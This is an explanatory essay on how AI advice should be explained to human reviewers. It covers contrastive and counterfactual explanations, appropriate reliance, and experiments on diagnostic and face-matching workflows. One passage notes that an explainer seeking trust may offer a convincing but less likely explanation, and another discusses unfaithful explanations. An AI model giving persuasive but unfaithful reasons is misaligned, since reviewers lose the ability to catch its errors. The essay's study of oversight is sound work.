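# Explaining AI Behaviour to Human Reviewers: What to Explain and When

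## What a reviewer needs from an explanation

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person, the reviewer, who accepts, changes or rejects the advice. For example, a program might suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, or a bank's model might recommend refusing a loan. Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to tell people why a system produced its output. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, and describes the hope behind XAI that people who understand a system will come to trust it. Reviewers need more than trust, because some of the advice will be wrong.

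A dermatologist has a photograph of a lesion on a patient's back, and the system proposes basal cell carcinoma, a form of skin cancer. To reject that diagnosis, she needs information about this case. The lesion might have a feature that fits the diagnosis badly, or another diagnosis might fit better. Failing that, she could use a reason to think that the system does poorly on photographs like this one. The system's overall accuracy isn't enough because, as Miller observes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), it stays the same from one decision to the next.

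### Complete descriptions and useful ones

Full transparency means access to a system's complete workings, whether code, formula, or parameters (the numbers it acquired in training). A meaningful explanation gives less than this, but enough for a particular person to judge or contest a particular output. The word "meaningful" comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" for certain automated decisions. Asghari, Birner and colleagues, in *What to explain when explaining is difficult?* (2021), interpret this as requiring information that the recipient can use to appeal, which need not include the system's entire technical functioning.

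A complete description can be too long to help a reviewer. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that during training a deep neural network derives its own method of deciding, through layers of processing that even its developers cannot easily interpret. They also note that people normally give few reasons for their own decisions. Someone who spent months deciding whether to change career will explain the choice in a few sentences, usually by naming the one factor that decided it. They argue that reasons longer or more technical than the purpose requires make a decision less transparent.

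Even if the reviewer could read everything, she might still be stuck. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. Suppose the owner had a full explanation that deduced the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. Many of the causes it listed would also be causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*. The dermatologist would have the same problem with a network's parameters. The same parameters produce both the system's good outputs and its bad ones, so a printout of them wouldn't show her what is different about this patient.

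Full transparency is still useful to some reviewers. Zerilli and colleagues quote draft guidance on the GDPR under which organisations should supply a complex mathematical explanation where experts need it to verify how a system works. An auditor with weeks to spend may want that kind of explanation, but a doctor with a patient in the room does not.

### Why this and not that

The smoking car illustrates a general view that people explain by contrast. Lipton notes that the same cause can satisfy one person and not another. Asked about a famine in India, a peasant may cite the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to store food. Both are right, because they are answering different questions. The peasant is explaining why there is famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is explaining why there is famine in India rather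 than in other countries that also had a drought. In such a question, the event that happened is the *fact*, and the alternative that did not happen is the *foil*.

Whether an answer is good then depends on the foil. On Lipton's account, the explainer has to find a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. An invitation from Monash University explains why a philosopher went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him too. The foil also makes the question answerable. "What would have been different if there had been no famine?" has too many answers, since there might have been rain or full granaries. Asking why India had a famine when other drought-stricken countries did not holds the drought fixed, which leaves the granaries as the explanation.

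Miller brought this work to AI researchers, who in his view had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He uses the example of a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why the program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The explanation doesn't need to mention eyes or wings. The number of legs can't explain why another picture was labelled "fly" rather than "beetle", because both have six. That explanation has to cite the number of eyes, which is five for flies and two for beetles in Miller's simplified table.

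The other half of the view is that people select a few causes from many. Miller cites an analysis of a story about a fatal car accident. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but its causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People asked to explain the accident name one or two. They favour causes that are unusual or intended. Faulty seals explain the loss of the Challenger space shuttle better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, although both were necessary for the explosion. The explainer also doesn't have to explain the cause itself. *Contrastive Explanation*, another essay by Lipton, points out that we can know a phenomenon's cause without knowing what caused that cause.

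Reviewers are seldom merely curious when they ask why a system gave an answer. They have usually half expected a different one, which serves as the foil. Miller reports the objection that not all why-questions have a foil, since a merely curious person may want the whole causal story of a fact. That seems right, but it rarely applies to reviewers. The practical difficulty is that a reviewer may not say which answer she expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes building the explanation around the answer that the person would probably have given. If our dermatologist was leaning towards melanoma, she would learn why the system's answer was carcinoma rather than melanoma, and could focus on that comparison.

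Selecting which causes to present is also risky, because the explainer can use the selection to steer the reviewer's judgment. Miller notes that an explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true cause. Such an explanation is worse than none for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

### Local, global, counterfactual

A *local explanation* gives the reasons for one output, for example that the system classified a lesion as carcinoma mainly because of its colour. A *global explanation* describes how the system behaves in general, including where it fails, for example that it does worse on blurred photographs. *Feature attribution*, a common way to build a local explanation, estimates how much each input contributed to the output. If a system puts a house in the "high price" class, the quality of construction might count strongly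 in favour and the age of the building slightly against.

A *counterfactual explanation* states what change to the input, preferably the smallest possible, would have changed the output. Asghari and colleagues describe a Finnish man whom a credit company refused a loan although he had no bad credit record. The company at first replied that it did not have to give him reasons. An investigation showed that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, lived in an urban area, or spoken Swedish rather than Finnish as his mother tongue. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice as discrimination. People often confuse counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones, which are similar but compare two outcomes rather than vary the input. The difference is less clear when a system can only answer yes or no.

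*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. If the system responded to dense hair around the lesion but its explanation cites an irregular border, the explanation is unfaithful even if the border is irregular. Miller separates explanation from justification on this basis. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, and need not describe how it was reached. Unfaithfulness is hard to avoid because many explanation methods replace the original model with a simpler approximation. People's explanations are no more faithful. Zerilli and colleagues stress how often human decision-makers mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, and conclude that critics hold machines to a double standard. They may be right, but the comparison shows only that reviewers should be wary of fluent reasons from people and machines alike.

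### Accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones

Whether an explanation has helped depends on what the reviewer does next. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong outputs, and *underreliance* is rejecting right ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that neither a reviewer's trust nor her rate of agreement with the system measures appropriate reliance, since she can agree for bad reasons or with bad advice.

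An invented example shows how much the usual figures can hide. A reviewer checks an AI's answers in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80. Each case has only two possible answers, so when she rejects a wrong one, she gets the right one. She reviews the cases once without explanations, then again with them, as if seeing the cases for the first time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
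| Accepts a right output | 72 | 78 |
| Rejects a right output (underreliance) | 8 | 2 |
| Rejects a wrong output | 10 | 4 |
| Accepts a wrong output (overreliance) | 10 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

The explanations did not change the reviewer's accuracy. They look like a success if we measure agreement, because she now accepts 94 outputs instead of 82, but she also catches only 4 errors instead of 10. If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, she is no worse off. If accepting a wrong output means a missed cancer, and rejecting a right one means an unnecessary second look, the explanations have done harm.

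*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier studies that found the same pattern as in the example: explanations made the person and the AI together more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The wider evidence is mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, with explanations among the interventions tested, and counted seven positive effects, five negative ones and six with no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about professional reviewers.

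### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In the 2023 paper, Miller attributes much of the problem to the recommendation itself. He describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which decision he thinks is right and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Most explainable AI works like Bluster, including the usual form of contrastive explanation, which gives evidence for the recommended option and against the others. A reviewer who doubts the recommendation gets no help judging her own idea. Recommendations also encourage fixation and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it.

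Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, need not recommend anything. In his sketch for skin lesions, the screen lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. The dermatologist picks basal cell carcinoma and sees that the lesion's place on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support it. She also sees that the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it, which gives her the grounds for rejecting a diagnosis that she lacked at the outset.

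Le and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation, the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and an observed feature *x*,

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 40 per cent of carcinomas bleed and 10 per cent of other lesions do (the figures are made up). The ratio is 4, and its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so bleeding is evidence for carcinoma. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which is evidence against carcinoma. This version of the program assumes the features are independent and adds up their weights. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same calculation to images in a working tool, demonstrated on skin cancer.

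To test the approach, Le and colleagues asked lay participants to judge from six features whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw no prediction, but was shown the evidence for and against all three price classes, and decided more accurately than either of the other groups. The third group also overrelied less than the group shown the prediction, but underrelied slightly more. They relied more on the evidence shown than on their own background knowledge, which is probably fine for lay people judging house prices but could be a problem for a doctor who knows something about the patient that the model does not.

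Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that Prudence makes them work harder. He reports that when he asked an audience of over 100 to choose, only three preferred Bluster, but that was only a show of preference at a talk. In experiments he cites, participants least liked the designs that made them think before seeing the advice, although those designs reduced overreliance. He therefore reserves evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, accepts the same trade-off for medicine and law.

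### When the explanation comes

Time to explore is exactly what many reviewers lack, and checking an explanation is itself work. The same information may be useful at one point and too late, or in the way, at another. Seven moments matter:

- Before first use, the reviewer can learn what the system is for and where it fails. Asghari and colleagues argue that for domain experts explainability starts here.
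- Before she sees the output, she can record a first judgement of her own. This is the two-step workflow.
- Together with the output, she gets case, advice and explanation at once, in a one-step workflow.
- On disagreement, she gets an explanation only if her answer and the system's differ.
- Under time pressure, she may have seconds. A complex explanation can suit a decision on a job application and be a hazard in an autonomous car.
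- Before an action takes effect, she can still stop a system that acts as well as advises.
- After the decision, the person it affects may want to contest it. Someone refused a loan gains little from a general account of the system and needs to know whether this refusal was a mistake.

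## Reading X-rays: diagnosis before or after the AI's advice

A radiologist opens an X-ray, usually with a note on the patient's history, looks for abnormalities, decides what she sees, perhaps asks a colleague, and signs a report. The AI's advice might be on the screen when she opens the image, or it might appear only after she has recorded her own diagnosis. The advice can come with an explanation, such as a box around the suspicious area. When the hospital installs the system, someone can also tell her what it is good and bad at.

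### Before the first image

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. As well as the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted a global explanation of the system, covering its strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "point-of-view", such as whether it tends to grade cancers severely. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

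The request was hard to meet. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe writing a briefing for such a system. Pathologists wanted to know how it handled difficult material such as crushed tissue, but the developers couldn't say at first because nobody had labelled the images that way. Standard accuracy figures didn't help much either, since the pathologists did not know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. They found one piece of practical advice most useful. Pathologists tend to mistake grade group 1, the mildest, for grade group 2, and the system is better at telling the two apart. A pathologist who is unsure between them should therefore consider the system's suggestion carefully when it assigns grade group 1.

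Twenty pathologists then used the system in a trial. Of the 17 who completed a final survey, nine mentioned this advice when asked what they remembered. Those nine graded 78 per cent of cases correctly with the AI's help, against 72 per cent for the others. Without the AI's help, the two groups scored 71 and 69 per cent, so the nine were probably not just better pathologists. But they may have paid more attention to the system in general, and the researchers only thought of the comparison afterwards.

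The advice about grade groups assumes that the pathologist already has an opinion when she looks at the AI's, but that depends on the workflow.

### Nineteen radiologists and forty dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist read X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each dog had. Eleven used the one-step workflow. The other eight used the two-step workflow, in which they made provisional diagnoses and could revise them after seeing the AI's advice. Both groups had a median of nine years' experience.

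The AI gave its confidence in every finding as a percentage, and a red triangle flagged findings at 60 per cent or above. It gave no other explanation. The correct answers came from an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had seen it. The researchers favoured images on which the panel had disagreed, so a diagnosis scored as wrong is sometimes one that several experts would share.

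| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis matches the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist marks a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right (findings that experts seldom dispute) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong (same findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Radiologist wants a second opinion on a finding that she sees and the AI did not flag | 11% | 6% |
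| Radiologist calls the AI useful (share of images) | 36% | 17% |

The AI alone was 94 per cent accurate, but a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93 per cent, because only 7 per cent of the findings were present. Most agreement with the AI was likewise agreement that a finding was absent. The flagged findings are more informative than these overall figures, and on them the one-step group followed the AI more often.

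Radiologists may have marked flagged findings as present more often because of the flag, or because those findings were easier to see. Findings that the AI scored at 55 to 59 per cent had no flag, and those at 60 to 65 per cent had one, although the two sets probably looked much alike. In the one-step group, the share that radiologists marked as present rose from 20 per cent below the threshold to 48 per cent above it. In the two-step group, it rose from 25 to 40 per cent. The two-step radiologists had made nearly all their decisions before they saw a flag, so their 15-point rise probably reflects mostly the images. The flag probably accounts for the other 13 points or so of the one-step group's 28-point rise.

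Seeing the AI's advice first made much less difference for critical findings. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need immediate care, the one-step group marked it 76 per cent of the time and the two-step group 65 per cent. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs to be tested separately.

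They had also expected the two-step workflow to take longer, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed with only 19 people. Even so, the two-step group felt that the AI slowed them down. They rated it 2.5 out of 7 on whether it had made them faster, compared with 4.2 from the one-step group.

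The researchers measured confidence by how often radiologists requested a second opinion. When radiologists saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, the one-step group requested one in 22 per cent of cases and the two-step group in 9 per cent. The one-step group seems to have treated disagreement with the AI as a warning, whereas most of the two-step group had made up their minds.

### Physicians who thought aloud

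A later experiment favoured the two-step workflow much more clearly. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) had physicians diagnose cases with the AI's advice given alongside the clinical information, after an initial diagnosis, or not at all. The physicians reasoned aloud so the researchers could follow how they used the information and the advice. Those who got the advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate and the best calibrated, meaning that their confidence best matched their chance of being right, while those without advice did worst.

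The recorded reasoning suggests why. Physicians who had to diagnose before seeing the AI's advice worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's rationale when the advice arrived. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

Suppose a patient is short of breath and has a swollen calf. If the physician sees the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia first, she may look for a cough and a fever, find them, and stop. If she has to make her own diagnosis first, she is more likely to notice the calf, which suggests a blood clot. When the AI then proposes pneumonia, she can check whether its rationale accounts for the swelling.

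Thinking aloud may make people more careful. All the participants did it, so it can't explain the difference between the groups, but the benefit of diagnosing first might be smaller for a doctor who works in silence.

### Does a first diagnosis waste good advice?

One objection to the two-step workflow is that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis will defend it. The veterinary radiologists' results seem to support this. After seeing the AI's advice, the two-step group changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. In 47 of the 70, they added a finding that the AI had flagged and they had missed.

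When their final diagnoses differed from the AI's, the radiologists in the two-step group would have done better to accept the AI's roughly two times out of three. We can estimate this because each finding is either present or absent, so whenever the radiologist and the AI differ, one of them is right. They differed on 11 per cent of findings, and the AI was 4 percentage points more accurate. So the AI was right and the radiologist wrong on about 7.5 per cent of findings, and the reverse was true on about 3.5 per cent.

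But the one-step group also rejected good advice, on 6 per cent of findings by the same calculation, and rightly rejected bad advice on 3 per cent. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded. They suggest that committing to a first diagnosis raised the rate of rejecting good advice by perhaps 1.5 percentage points, a small part of the total, and slightly increased the number of AI errors that the radiologists caught.

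On the findings that experts seldom dispute, the two-step group was 2 points less accurate when the AI was right and 4 points more accurate when it was wrong. If every mistake is equally bad, the AI would have to be wrong a third of the time for the two workflows to do equally well, and this one was wrong on only 6 per cent of all findings. At that rate, the two-step workflow is better only if following the AI's wrong advice is more than about eight times as bad as ignoring its correct advice. That could be true of some diagnoses. With so few radiologists, though, both differences could be due to chance, and the calculation mainly shows that the better workflow depends on how often the AI errs and how much harm its errors do.

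The objection is harder to reconcile with the result of Yin and colleagues, whose physicians benefited more from contradiction when they had diagnosed first. It may matter a great deal that those physicians could examine the AI's rationale, while the veterinary radiologists got only a percentage and a triangle. If a radiologist has just looked at a lung and seen nothing, she can't tell from a triangle what she missed. Fogliato and colleagues offer another explanation, that people prefer to avoid the effort of reopening a finished analysis. The two explanations are compatible, since a good reason would make the effort seem more worthwhile.

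In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight participants scored arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep. They received AI advice either at the start or later as a quality check, and either with or without an explanation. Their counts were most accurate when the advice came later and with an explanation. The sample is small, but we would expect this result if people need a reason to reconsider their own scoring.

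Giving reasons may not be enough for every doctor. *The Devil's Advocate*, a randomised experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (specialists in rehabilitation), starts from the premise that contradiction is more conspicuous when the advice comes after the doctor's own diagnosis. Senior doctors, whose standing rests on their independent judgement, may take that contradiction as a threat. Fogliato and colleagues prefer to look for ways to fix the one-step workflow. For example, they propose that a radiologist who disagrees with a high-confidence AI prediction about a critical finding should write down why or get a second radiologist's opinion.

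### A box on the image or a typical case

A randomised experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation for diagnostic advice. The participants were 220 physicians in the United States, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, and the advice was right for six and wrong for two. They saw each image before the advice appeared but did not record a diagnosis at that point, so the procedure falls somewhere between one-step and two-step.

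One group saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the image that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw what the researchers called a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the proposed condition with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. When the advice was right, 92.8 per cent of diagnoses were correct among physicians shown the box and 85.3 per cent among those shown the typical image. When the advice was wrong, the figures fell to 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference between the groups that could easily be chance.

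The pathologists may still have been right to ask for global explanations. They wanted to know where the system fails, and a typical picture of pneumonia doesn't show that.

The low scores with wrong advice matter more than the gap between the two kinds of explanation. One X-ray showed a collapsed left lung. With correct advice from the AI, 144 of 155 physicians got the diagnosis right, compared with 11 of 58 when the advice was pneumonia. The advice was assigned at random, so it almost certainly caused the difference. There was no group without advice, so we can't tell how many physicians would have recognised the collapsed lung unaided.

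The researchers also measured how quickly physicians sided with the AI, which they describe as reliance without verification. A box is quick to look at, and physicians accepted advice faster when it came with one, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did not seem to notice the box's influence, as they rated both kinds of advice about equally useful. Asking doctors which explanation they find useful is therefore a poor way to choose one.

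*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared the performance of another group of radiologists with and without explanations of the AI's predictions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Radiologists with explanations followed 82.1 per cent of the AI's correct predictions, against 72.4 per cent for those without. But they overruled only 50.8 per cent of its wrong predictions, against 57.7 per cent for those without. The invented reviewer in the previous section showed the same pattern but did not become more accurate.

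Averages can also hide large differences between doctors. In another trial, ten sonographers estimated fetal age from scans. Seeing a model's prediction reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them.

### What the extra step costs

Studies of eye doctors help test whether any of this fits into a working day. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) studied how ophthalmologists in Denmark, who already have a heavy workload, view measures to stop AI advice from anchoring them. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency and accuracy in both diagnosis and treatment. Its title describes lost efficiency as a pitfall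 of explainable AI, which seems right, because an explanation that improves one diagnosis can still take time from the next patient.

In the sleep experiment, explanations roughly doubled the median time, and sessions took about twice as long when the AI came late as when it came first. If the two effects multiply, the most accurate arrangement takes about four times as long as the fastest. Six of the eight participants preferred to start with the AI, citing speed and confidence. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* considers the extra time for explanations justified, because performance and acceptance were both much better with them. Some participants worked about as fast with explanations as the fastest did without them, so practice may reduce the extra time. The study recommends the late check specifically for audits, teaching and complex cases.

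Other explanations add very little time. The radiologists who gained 4.7 points worked as fast as those without explanations. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and 23 on advice with a typical image. The time probably depends on how much the doctor has to read and how much finished work they have to revisit. A hospital could therefore put a box on every image and reserve the two-step workflow for diagnoses where a wrong answer does the most harm.

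### Older systems and newer explanations

Most of these experiments used AI that is now old. The veterinary tool averaged the predictions of eight convolutional neural networks for image recognition, and it analysed one X-ray at a time, without the patient's history. The prostate system also matched patterns, and it sometimes labelled one half of a gland cancerous and the other half healthy. The chest X-ray experiment used no AI; radiologists prepared the advice and explanations to imitate a good system. The 2025 paper on timing also builds on older work, since Yin, Ngiam and Teo had earlier published a plan for an experiment of this kind.

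The finding that people rely on a flag doesn't depend much on what produced the flag, but the choice of workflow does. If a newer system errs less often, diagnosing before seeing its advice will catch fewer errors, so the case for the two-step workflow depends even more on how harmful the remaining errors are.

Newer systems can also explain a diagnosis in fluent prose. A 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine*, reported in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, tested such explanations with primary care physicians and lay people. It compared four forms of advice on skin conditions: a prediction with a confidence figure alone, or with similar images, a heat map of the influential regions, or an explanation written by a language model. According to DHInsights (2026), adding an explanation could sometimes do more harm than good, and the mere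 presence of one may be too persuasive. A doctor who has already written down her own diagnosis can at least compare it with the AI's explanation.

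## Matching faces: advice at once, on request or after disagreement

An AI system could show its advice only when the reviewer asks for it, or only when her answer differs from the AI's. Either rule would make her look at the case before the advice can influence her. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested both rules on the simple task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Border officers do something similar when they compare a traveller with a passport photo.

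Participants saw two greyscale photographs of men's faces side by side and pressed a key for "match" or "mismatch". Half of the pairs showed the same man. The AI's predictions came from Facenet, a publicly available neural network for face recognition, and 92.5 per cent of them were right. Participants knew the AI could be wrong, but not how often, and they got no feedback on their answers.

| Experiment | Participants | Advice at once | Alternative |
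|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 80 | Prediction appears with the faces | Prediction appears only on request |
| 1b | 77 | Prediction and a similarity score appear with the faces | Prediction appears with the faces, score only on request |
| 2 | 86 | Prediction appears with the faces | Participant answers first, sees the prediction only if it differs, and answers again |

In none of the three experiments did the two arrangements differ significantly in overall accuracy. They did differ in which mistakes people made.

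### What people ask for, and why

In the first experiment, participants asked for the prediction on 27 per cent of the pairs. Kokje and colleagues think they asked when they could not decide, because they then mostly followed the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. On the other pairs, they did not see the prediction, so it could neither mislead nor help them. Their odds of a correct answer on these pairs were about twice as high as those of people who saw the advice at once when the AI was wrong, and about a quarter lower when it was right. The AI was rarely wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

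A request button does little to protect people from bad advice, because they press it when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to judge the advice.

In experiment 1b, all participants saw the AI's prediction, but some saw the similarity score behind it automatically and others only on request. The AI classed a pair as a match if the score was above 60 per cent. Participants who had to request the score did so on 12 per cent of pairs when the prediction was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. After asking, they agreed with the AI less often than people who got the score automatically. The score was the same in both arrangements, so participants probably asked for it when they doubted the prediction, and still had doubts after seeing the number. They did worse as a result when the AI was right. They did slightly better when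 it was wrong, but there were too few such pairs to be sure.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that the score was worse than useless. That may be a little harsh, because people chose when to ask for it and may have asked about the pairs they found hardest. Still, nobody can tell from a similarity of 55 per cent which feature of the two faces to look at again.

### Silence when both are wrong

Experiment 2 added a condition without AI, and participants did better with either form of advice than without any. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance, but that people also ignore correct advice more often. This describes what happened on the pairs where advice appeared. When the advice contradicted an answer participants had already given, they changed it only 44 per cent of the time.

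The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because these participants saw advice only on pairs where their own initial answer disagreed with it. If we count all pairs, including those shown without advice, the trade-off reverses. The table converts the published percentages into counts per 1,000 pairs.

| Per 1,000 pairs | Advice at once | Advice after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, final answer right | 869 | 885 |
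| AI right, final answer wrong | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, final answer right | 54 | 47 |
| AI wrong, final answer wrong | 21 | 28 |
| Correct answers | 923 | 932 |

The AI was wrong on 75 of the 1,000 pairs. On 19 of these, the participant's first answer was wrong too, so no advice appeared. On the other 56, the first answer was right, but participants changed it 9 times after seeing the AI's prediction. These are the 28 errors in the right-hand column. The benefit came from the 58 answers that participants corrected, out of 98 pairs on which the AI was right and the first answer was wrong.

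When there are only two possible answers, advice that appears only on disagreement can only move people towards the AI's answer. It can correct their mistakes or lead them to abandon right answers, but it can't help when they and the AI make the same mistake. Explanations that appear only on disagreement have the same limitation. It mattered little in this experiment because people and Facenet mostly failed on different pairs. It would matter more if the AI had learned from human decisions and repeated their errors.

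Participants were good at judging disagreements. They switched to the AI's answer on 59 per cent of the pairs where it was right and 16 per cent of those where it was wrong. This raised their accuracy to 93.2 per cent, just above that of the AI alone. But each participant saw only three wrong predictions per condition, so the figures for AI errors are less reliable. When asked to rate their confidence after a disagreement, participants were confident if they had rightly rejected the advice, but if they had rightly accepted it they were no more confident than when they made a mistake. A supervisor who double-checked the low-confidence answers would therefore spend some of that time on answers that participants had rightly changed.

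Kokje and colleagues recommend delayed advice for high-risk work such as passport control, where scepticism is valuable. They also say that ignoring correct advice is the bigger problem when the AI is much better than people, as it often is at matching faces. Both points apply to passport control but favour opposite choices, so the decision there would have to depend on how much worse it is to admit an impostor than to delay an honest traveller.

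### Three ways to make people think

Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgements. Psychologists call these *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, giving the carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour as its explanation. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

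Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once, with or without a confidence figure. Others had one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the advice appeared only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** they used the two-step workflow, answering once before they saw the advice.
- **Wait:** they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

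When the AI was wrong, people chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64 per cent of the time if the advice appeared at once and 48 per cent of the time under the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share of correct choices from 8 to 27 per cent, but people with no AI chose correctly 49 per cent of the time on the same meals. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

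Across all meals, the share was 56 per cent with advice at once and 57 per cent with forcing, which is no real difference. If people caught more of the AI's errors without doing better overall, they must have done worse when it was right, by about 5 percentage points on these figures. Kokje and colleagues describe the same trade-off. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell whether the effect came from asking, answering first or waiting.

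Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. They also rated them lower for trust and willingness to use the system, but those differences could be due to chance. The clearer pattern was that participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing might mainly help people who already think hard. They split participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing cut overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent in the high group and from 50 to 37 per cent in the low group, though the drop in the low group could be chance. The high group also gained more on the full task of choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient,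 from 8 to 29 per cent in the high group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the low group. The worry therefore has some support, but less than the overreliance figures suggest. Only the high group trusted and liked the forcing designs less than advice at once. Buçinca and colleagues infer that people who enjoy mental effort less might accept stricter designs.

### Do people read the explanation?

Forcing is supposed to work by making people engage with the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bremen found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. They asked people to predict from university records whether a student would graduate or drop out, and analysed 283 participants, all of whom used the two-step workflow. The AI was right on 11 of 15 students. Some participants saw only its prediction,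 while others also saw which facts about the student had most influenced the prediction, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who were shown it, 87 per cent failed the test. Their accuracy on the task was about the same as that of people tested in person, so they weren't careless about the task itself. The test case was the easiest of the set, and everyone's first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had little reason to read the explanation. Some may also have read the instruction and declined to give an answer they knew was wrong.

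Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45 per cent of cases, and about half as long when it agreed with them as when it didn't. These timings also suggest that it is sensible to save the explanation for disagreements, since people hardly read it otherwise. The drawback, as the face-matching experiment showed, is that nobody gets a warning when the person and the AI make the same mistake.

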